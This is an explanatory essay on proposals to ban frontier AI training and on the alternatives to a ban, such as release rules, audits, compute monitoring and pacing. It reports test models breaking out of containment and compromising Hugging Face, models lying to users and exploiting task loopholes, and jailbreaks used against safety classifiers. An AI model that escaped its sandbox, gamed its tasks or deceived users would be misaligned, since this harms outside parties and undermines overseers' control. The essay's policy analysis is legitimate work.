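# Alternatives to banning the training of frontier AI, and whether they are underrated

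## What would a training ban forbid, and what are the alternatives?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies make such models, most prominently OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. A training ban is a legal prohibition on training or developing AI above a stated threshold. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have drafted several since 2023. Most of these drafters fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI that exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Critics of a ban would keep training legal and instead regulate model releases, company disclosures, who holds AI chips, the speed of development and who pays for damage.

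A model goes through several stages before the public can use it, and much of the disagreement is about the stage at which a law should apply.

### From chips to release

Training a frontier model starts with chips. In this debate, "compute" means computing power or the chips that supply it. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, points out in Persuasion that only a few firms dominate the supply: TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines used to make them, and Nvidia in the United States produces most of the leading designs. Developers install thousands of these chips in data centres that can draw as much power as a small city. A government can already act at this stage, through export controls, a register of chip owners or building permits. It can also try compute monitoring, which is finding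 out who holds large numbers of AI chips and what they run on them.

The next stage is pretraining. Engineers feed a huge amount of data through a neural network while an automatic procedure adjusts the network's parameters, which number in the hundreds of billions or more, until the network captures the patterns in the data. Engineers measure the computation this takes in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. It appeals to legislators because a company can calculate the total before training begins, from the number of chips, their speed and the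 training time. Nobody can calculate the finished model's abilities in the same way, and how well training compute serves as a proxy for them is disputed.

Post-training is any training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Post-training usually takes less compute than pretraining, so a law with a single high compute threshold could miss it.

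Testing overlaps with both. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems. A law can require such tests, and it can also place an embedded evaluator inside the developer, meaning an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access. Testing also carries risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this episode and similar ones at Anthropic and Meta.

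Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before release. Companies put some of that use toward building the next model. If AI does enough of the work, the result is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a more capable successor. A law that applies only from release would not cover internal use before then.

Release makes the model available outside the company. Most customers use a model over the internet while the company keeps the parameters. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them, and no regulator can recall the copies. Running a trained model, called inference, also requires chips, so a government can at least in principle order a data centre to switch a dangerous model off.

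### What the proposals forbid

The first widely publicized demand was for a pause, a training ban meant to be temporary. In March 2023 more than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and researchers signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but no government did. The letter's request now appears in the findings of a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

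Treaty drafts appeared by the end of 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sketched a worldwide moratorium, drawing on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Other proposals set more than one compute limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes one by Bilge under which only a joint international laboratory could build models above 10^23 FLOP and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil set the threshold for their proposed international consortium at 10^24.

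The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, signed by tens of thousands of people including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on its development. The prohibition would be lifted only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports the step. Unlike earlier proposals, the statement set no time limit or compute threshold. It also did not specify what would count as consensus or who would judge it.

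Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, drafted a treaty to put that sentence into effect. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. The treaty would separately cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed the 10^24 limit and their developers had published many of them for download.

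The treaty deliberately sets the ban's training threshold below DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, so that people could keep using today's models but nobody could train an equal or a successor. It would also require every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to move to a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at their full rated speed, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, which is why the treaty can exempt smaller clusters.

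A third part of the treaty, surely the hardest for many readers to accept, restricts research. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year as algorithms improve. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a training run at the bottom of the monitored band would then match one at the ban line today. So Scher and colleagues would forbid work on better general-purpose training methods, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The penalties fall on states, starting with sanctions and visa bans and ending, as a last resort, with sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on the facilities. Countries that left the treaty or never joined could face the same penalties as members.

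Legislators have proposed blunter measures that rely less on numerical limits. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the data centre bill on 25 March 2026 (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). It would freeze the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, defined to include any site above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. The freeze would last until Congress had provided for federal approval of AI products before release, a share of the gains for workers, and protection against higher electricity bills and harm to the climate. Congress would also have to end the moratorium expressly. The bill is a training ban only in a loose sense, because a company could still train any model in the data centres it already had.

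The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders announced on 3 September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would restrict development itself. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal department is running and has set rules for reviewing models. Sanders and Casar's first one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that might have included models already on sale. When the two introduced the bill on 23 September, the announcement from Sanders's office, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead described AI that "exceeds"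 human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Neither summary gives a compute threshold for "advanced AI", so the scope of the pause would depend largely on how the statute and then the department defined the term.

Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and loss of their charters. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement and the use of AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of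 passing a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won the midterm elections, but President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developers would find it hard to apply this definition to their own models, so ControlAI's draft text works mainly through "precursors". The government would have to monitor compute and list certain skills, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money and develop dangerous technology without meaningful human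 direction. Work designed to materially improve one of those skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Automated AI research, in which the system itself shapes the designs or methods without a person approving each material stage, would be an offence in itself. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. These clauses might restrict developers well before anything that most people would call superintelligence existed.

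The bill is unlikely to become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers remained open to narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Private members' bills seldom become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would go little further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

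One day before that date, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco and asked a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. The order they seek has no compute threshold and no definition of superintelligence. It would prohibit more than any of the bills, but only for the five defendants. Products already on the market would stay available, as Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes. Some state governments are asking for less. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*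 describes a Florida motion to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and suits by eight states that would stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

### How a ban ends

Proposed bans differ in whether and how they would end, and supporters of one may well oppose another. The British draft has no expiry date and no condition for lifting the ban. The superintelligence clause in the Sanders-Casar bill is also permanent. The 2023 letter called for a pause with a minimum length, after which labs could resume training whether or not anyone had learned anything.

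A conditional ban lifts when somebody shows that it is safe to continue. The October 2025 statement and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues both take this form. The treaty has unlimited duration, but its suggested conditions for lifting the ban include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and a consensus that the field's methods work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect this to take perhaps decades. If nobody ever meets the conditions, the ban is effectively permanent.

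The Sanders-Casar pause on advanced AI is unusual because it would end once a department opened with rules in place, whether or not anyone had shown that the technology had become safer. Developers would provide proof of safety afterwards, when they sought federal approval to deploy each system.

### The case for a ban

Advocates argue first that nobody knows how to make these systems safe, including the people who build them. Miotti says engineers grow them from data and can test the result and add guardrails, but cannot read its inner workings. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at much easier problems. Users can still talk models out of their safety rules, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their makers'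 efforts. Advocates therefore see little reason to expect developers to succeed the first time with a system smarter than they are.

Scher and colleagues' second claim is that humanity could probably survive the other dangers they list, such as mass unemployment, cyberattacks or even war, but could not recover from AI able to disempower it for good. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. In the 2023 survey that the paper cites, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. These estimates are opinions, and nobody has a method for checking them. But the argument does not need an exact figure, because it works at 10% and, for most people, would still work at 2%.

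Advocates of a ban want to stop training rather than some later stage because, they say, no one can predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time it can be tested, it already exists. A government then has to control every copy and every use, which takes far more intrusive powers than counting chips. A thief may steal the parameters, or the company may already have used the model to help develop its successor. I think most critics would grant that this is the strongest part of the case, at least for models dangerous enough to do harm from inside the laboratory.

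On this view, the companies cannot stop by themselves because each expects the others to carry on. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said in 2026 that they would favour slowing down if others did too. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, lists earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt if their models outran their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. OpenAI did say later that month that it had paused training its most capable models. Some employees want the law to decide for them. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking personally, called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future". The same logic applies to countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would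 catch up in around six months, so they want a treaty that both governments can verify.

Advocates also think the chance to act is passing. A ban is enforceable while frontier training needs thousands of scarce chips, but it gets harder to enforce as algorithms improve and hardware spreads. Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that their treaty would be sufficient if governments adopted it then, and warned that delay could undermine it. A year later, the plaintiffs in San Francisco allege that the companies are "handing over AI research and development to AI itself", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. If the plaintiffs are right, the need for a ban has grown, but the treaty Scher and colleagues designed is less likely to be sufficient.

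The most concrete evidence for a ban comes from the incidents of summer 2026, in which unreleased models did real damage to outside companies. The incidents are weaker evidence that AI systems try to escape. Anthropic's models apparently reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner (Mondaq, 2026). Better containment would have prevented those cases without any limit on training.

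Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and creating surveillance powers that a government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the milder options fail. Defences may lag behind attacks, and some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may be infeasibly hard to defend against. Using AI to solve the alignment problem requires AI that people can already trust or at least control.

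### The alternatives

Some people who want a prohibition also want other measures. Anthony Aguirre, a prominent advocate of preventing superintelligence, argues in *How to not build AGI* (2025) that governments must prohibit runaway progress to superintelligence but manage powerful general systems like those already in use. Some of the tools he proposes could serve either purpose, such as chips that report their location or that stop working when a regulator withholds a licence.

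Several alternatives have been adopted or proposed. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a House bill that would have a federal agency track AI self-improvement, and the July statement that the bill responds to. In that statement, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means for "pacing", which is limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without ending development. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes Sobel's proposal in Britain for emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. The British government has rejected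 the proposal.

| Alternative | Stage it acts on | Harm it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on release | Between testing and release | Misuse by outsiders; unsafe products |
| Disclosure and outside audits | Training, testing and internal deployment | Dangers that a company misses or conceals |
| Compute monitoring | Chips, data centres and large training runs | Undeclared development of dangerous models |
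| Pacing | Training and internal deployment | Capabilities that outrun safety work; recursive self-improvement |
| Liability and insurance | Mostly after harm, with incentives at every earlier stage | Careless development and damage to third parties |
| Stronger defences | Outside the company, before and after release | Cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and other misuse |
| Emergency shutdown powers | Inference in data centres | A catastrophe already under way |

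## Who says the alternatives are underrated, and is the charge fair?

Many opponents of a training ban think it distracts from better policies. When they call those policies underrated, they may mean that lawmakers and commentators give them too little attention, or that people know about them but underestimate how much harm they would prevent. They often make both complaints at once, but evidence for one does little to support the other, because a legislature can pass dozens of disclosure laws that achieve nothing or ignore a measure that would have worked.

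### What the critics want instead

One of the first critics of the Sanders-Casar bill was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had urged the US Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency. On the day the bill was announced, Marcus (2026) objected in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI was too broad and would leave America behind. He also thinks the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure AI against people and focus on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones.

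Yet Marcus is open to a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years. Instead of the permanent ban, he suggests wording from Anthony Aguirre that would let companies keep making narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy "only if and when" they showed an independent authority, with high assurance, that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a standard to meet, and so a reason to do the research.

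Some of his objections do not apply well to Sanders and Casar's bill. It would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, although the American ban would apply whether or not other countries joined. The department it proposes would also oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, which were no longer hypothetical by September 2026.

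Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thinks the danger is much lower. In his statement for ITIF (2026), he calls many of the most dire risks speculative and the benefits already tangible. He wants safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside development, with more support from Congress. He thinks the sponsors overlook what would be lost without faster medical research and higher productivity. He isn't really complaining that safety work is neglected, since he says developers and the federal government already devote substantial resources to it. He doesn't say what evidence would persuade him that those resources were too small.

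Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic effects of AI at Stanford, replied to Andrea Miotti in July 2026 in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems, and he would limit what people may do with AI rather than how capable it may become. He writes that talk of extinction risks drowning out that more sober discussion, and he thinks it also obscures AI's value against other threats. A model that can help design a virus could also help design a vaccine, so a ban might prevent the vaccine.

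Much of Kaplan's case rests on the claim that computers have no goals beyond those that people give them. He cites the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, because it finished its assigned test and reported the results. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought the model was trying to escape, but it is less reassuring about safety, because the model broke into another company's systems while doing what OpenAI had asked. Kaplan also argues that self-improvement must level off, just as no programmer can make a browser fetch a page before the user asks for it. He is probably right, but he gives no reason to think that AI would level off anywhere near human ability.

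Two legal scholars, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, offer a fuller programme in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI may bring a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody yet knows what such systems will do or how best to govern them. They also assume that governments will eventually have to oversee AI because of its military importance, and that the staff, legal powers and secure channels needed will take years to build.

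Winter and Bullock's list includes company reports to government, outside audits, whistleblower protection, model testing, better security against theft and more competitive pay for government experts. The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, but the two think even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is worth funding, because so much depends on the transition.

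This reasoning resembles ban advocates' argument from a small chance of extinction, but Winter and Bullock don't think that argument justifies a ban. They say powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. They also distrust rules that governments write before understanding a technology. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately. But Winter and Bullock's plan depends on officials noticing the danger in time and acting on it, and the essay doesn't specify what evidence should prompt them to act.

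Other critics would add little new law. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, would enforce existing laws on fraud, hacking and privacy, fill the gaps with narrow rules, and help businesses get the latest tools for defending their computers. He makes the complaint about attention most directly, arguing that talk of total shutdowns obscures the policy discussions that need to happen. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* also puts defence first, calling for efforts to help Americans stay ahead in finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

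In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, before any of these bills, some participants rejected a blanket ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 and proposed a conditional pause. Standard tests would check for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. A developer whose model failed would have to stop until it could show that the danger would not arise. Supporters argued that safety researchers would then have stronger models to study, and that visible evidence of danger might win support for a longer pause. Others wanted every country to immediately pass a law banning, from 2025, any system larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed. Governments have never created that regulator. A weakness of the conditional pause is that testing can itself be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, some of the models that broke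 into outside companies did so while developers were testing them.

### Have lawmakers ignored the alternatives?

Marcus, Castro, Kaplan, and Winter and Bullock cite no survey of experts comparing bans with the alternatives, and no measure of how much attention each receives. Laws are easier to count, and Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that American states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data centre laws in 2026 by 1 July. They enacted 159 and 37 in all of 2025. More than 1,500 AI bills were under consideration in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026).

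These totals exaggerate the attention to frontier models. Brennen found state legislators moving towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, and many of the bills concern subjects such as companion chatbots. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers only three states with frontier oversight laws. California enacted its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, all three laws protect whistleblowers and require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, and its House passed the bill unanimously. In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat have drafted a bill that would apply much of the states' approach nationwide.

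Measured by legislation, disclosure rules have received far more attention than training bans. None of the bans in the previous section has become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, and he did so only in September 2026. He intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

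There is also little sign of the crowding out that Raus describes. Illinois's governor signed that state's law more than three months after Sanders introduced his data centre moratorium. Two weeks after the Sanders-Casar announcement, Governor Gavin Newsom of California told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and kill switches (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Only 29 states had passed an AI law by July, down from 39 a year earlier, but Brennen suspects the drop is due to pressure from the Trump administration, which has set up a task force to challenge state laws it considers too burdensome. Most legislatures had finished for the year before September, so any effect of the Sanders-Casar bill on state lawmaking would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

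The charge of neglect is fairer for tools that require more of companies. Winter and Bullock point out that the California and New York laws essentially require developers to publish the kind of safety documents they were already writing voluntarily. Moses notes that no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. The federal government abandoned the reporting rule that Winter and Bullock admire after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Winter and Bullock add that a bipartisan Senate bill on testing never had a serious chance of passing, and that Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding of the American equivalent.

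Even Marcus's agency faces resistance. Forkast reports that all 20 members of the G20 endorsed principles in September that advise against creating new regulators for AI. Moses repeats an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California. He gives no matching figure for people working towards a ban, so we can't tell which of the two is more neglected.

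### Do people expect too little of the alternatives?

The frontier AI laws are too new to have much of a record. California's is little more than a year old, and Illinois's is five months old. It is easier to find out what their drafters expect of them.

When Illinois's governor signed the bill, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, presented it as a middle way. The Daily Herald quotes him as saying that governments had made cars, electricity and air travel safe enough for people to trust, rather than outlawing them or leaving them alone. By September he wanted more, and joined a group that included the lead sponsors of all three state laws in issuing *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The statement called coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" and asked the companies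 to negotiate a pacing framework at once and let third parties verify it. The group did not offer pacing as a replacement for government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

The legislators who wrote the disclosure laws don't expect them to be enough to protect against catastrophe. That is an opinion rather than a measurement of the laws' effects, but it makes it hard to argue that the public underrates the laws as protection. The same legislators think highly of pacing, which is also an alternative to a ban. The alternatives are too varied for a single verdict, since someone who defends one may have little faith in another.

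### The opposite charge

Supporters of a ban believe the ban is the underrated option. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, says that export controls and pre-release tests "fall far short". In his view, these measures treat AI as a powerful cyberweapon, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives with no human in control. He thinks most policymakers have never seriously considered the danger because AI executives have mainly told them about profits.

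After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for pacing, Miotti replied in September, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is probably too strong. Scher and colleagues want their treaty largely because it would give alignment research more time, and slowing down might give it some of that time too.

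Much of this quarrel concerns what is politically possible. Winter and Bullock write that a treaty against frontier development and a data centre moratorium have "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon in America or Europe, and events since April have not proved them wrong. They also think both are bad policies, but they tell readers who disagree to support the milder measures while continuing to campaign for more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone. On the book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they answer that stopping would not be unrealistic if world leaders came to believe the danger was real. Predicting that a ban will fail can also help make it fail, if experts withhold their support because they expect everyone else to do so.

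Miotti's evidence that a ban could succeed is mixed. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Obama, both signed the October 2025 statement, though they agree on little else. Miotti also cites more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who want binding limits "up to" a ban, but that group may include people who would settle for less.

His historical example is nuclear non-proliferation, which many people also thought hopeless. He notes that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Free Beacon draws the opposite lesson, because four more countries have acquired the bomb since the treaty recognised five nuclear powers. Those four countries are the more worrying part of the record for a ban on superintelligence. The ban's supporters believe that a single developer anywhere could kill everyone, so they need a treaty that works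 better than the nuclear one has.

### Where bans and alternatives overlap

Most proposed bans include several of the alternatives. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* combined its cap with emergency response plans, new communication channels and whistleblower protection, and called for negotiations to create an international enforcement agency. Sanders and Casar want their department to monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of experts. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposed an international body to watch AI development, but acknowledged that the body would struggle to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. Supporters of a ban therefore have reason to want better monitoring too, because only the honest would comply with a ban that nobody can check.

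Some of the alternatives include a power to stop training. Marcus opposes a permanent ban, but he prefers Aguirre's wording, which may be stricter than the Sanders-Casar pause. The pause ends without any proof of safety, whereas Aguirre's wording would require each developer to prove safety before building a system beyond the limit. If no developer ever could, the prohibition would never end.

Kaplan's approval scheme is harder to classify because he does not say when approval would be required. A regulator that had to approve systems before training would hold much the same power as the authority in Aguirre's wording, but if approval came just before sale, the dangerous model might already exist. Supporters of a prohibition are similarly unclear about how their policy would work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* presents a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy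 writer Dean Ball. The host remarks that the usual analogy is the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines one by one. He shares neither side's certainty. He takes the risk of doom seriously but dislikes the idea of such a regulator for AI, and he thinks the analogy supports Ball's point that the October 2025 statement would be hard to turn into effective policy.

The proposals differ most in what a company may do while the evidence about danger is still unclear.

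| Proposal | Frontier training in the meantime | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Paused, with superintelligence banned permanently | A working department with rules ends the pause; only Congress could lift the ban |
| Marcus, using Aguirre's wording | Forbidden for systems beyond a set level of intelligence, generality and autonomy | A developer satisfies an independent authority |
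| Kaplan in Persuasion | Legal, but the more powerful systems need approval at some stage | A regulator refuses approval |
| Bores and colleagues | Legal, at a pace the companies agree on | Progress on safety overtakes progress on capabilities |
| Winter and Bullock | Legal | Evidence of an intolerable risk leads to new regulation |
| ITIF | Legal | No stopping power proposed |

The positions in the table reflect a disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. Winter and Bullock argue from a rough rule that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, so a government should have to show that a restriction is necessary. Aguirre's wording puts the burden on the developer. The historical record supports Winter and Bullock's rule for most inventions, but it can't settle how to treat a technology whose worst failure would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

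People who accept Winter and Bullock's approach can still disagree about whether it is time to regulate. Winter and Bullock wrote in April, before the summer's break-ins, that firm regulation may become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A supporter of a pause could reasonably say that this is the kind of evidence Winter and Bullock were waiting for. Winter and Bullock could reply that one company's faster progress is a reason to demand more information before stopping everyone.

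It is also hard to define what a ban should forbid. Reason points out that the full text of the Sanders-Casar bill bans any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so on a plain reading the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The full text makes Marcus's objection that the bill is too broad look stronger than it did when the bill was announced.

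Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. Such a law could leave ordinary training legal while forbidding the activity that many advocates of a ban fear most. Its drafters would first have to define recursive self-improvement, a term that appears once in the September bill without a definition.

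## Can rules on releasing a model prevent the harm?

Casar's narrower bill would restrict what a company does with AI inside its own laboratory. A release rule would let a company train whatever it likes, but require it to show that the finished model is safe enough before customers can use it. Governments already regulate aircraft and medicines in roughly this way, and some of the companies that would be subject to a release rule are asking for one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI called on Congress in September to require safety evaluations before deployment.

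### How a release rule works

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to airliners and wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Until then he had mostly supported disclosure laws, because nobody could say exactly which dangers would appear or how best to test for them. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software.

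A regulator first has to decide which models to test. Amodei would use a compute threshold, and the framework that Anthropic (2026) published the same month sets it at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The framework would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Testers would then check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems, whether its developer could lose control of it, and whether it could automate research in ways that make these dangers worse.

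The US government already runs some tests like these by agreement with the companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what the underlying model can do. The safeguards need separate tests. Many are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Testers try to get round them with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks.

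Someone then has to judge the results. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic's framework would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. It also suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that companies can't choose a lenient one.

The standard is the vaguest part. Under Anthropic's framework, the test is whether a model poses "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with its safeguards working, and the framework gives no number. There is probably no honest way to give one yet, because AI has nothing like the decades of accident investigations that aviation regulators can draw on. To stop officials from punishing companies they dislike, the framework suggests letting the agency act only on listed failures, such as a missing report, an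 evaluator who had too little time or access, or an assessment that found a significant risk. Under that limit, the agency could do nothing about a reassuring evaluation it distrusted if the evaluator was qualified and the paperwork complete.

After finding a failure, the agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it had corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic leaves open whether the agency could do this on its own authority or would have to go to court. An airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator has certified it, but Anthropic's framework doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a finished model. The framework is therefore looser than the comparison in Amodei's essay suggests.

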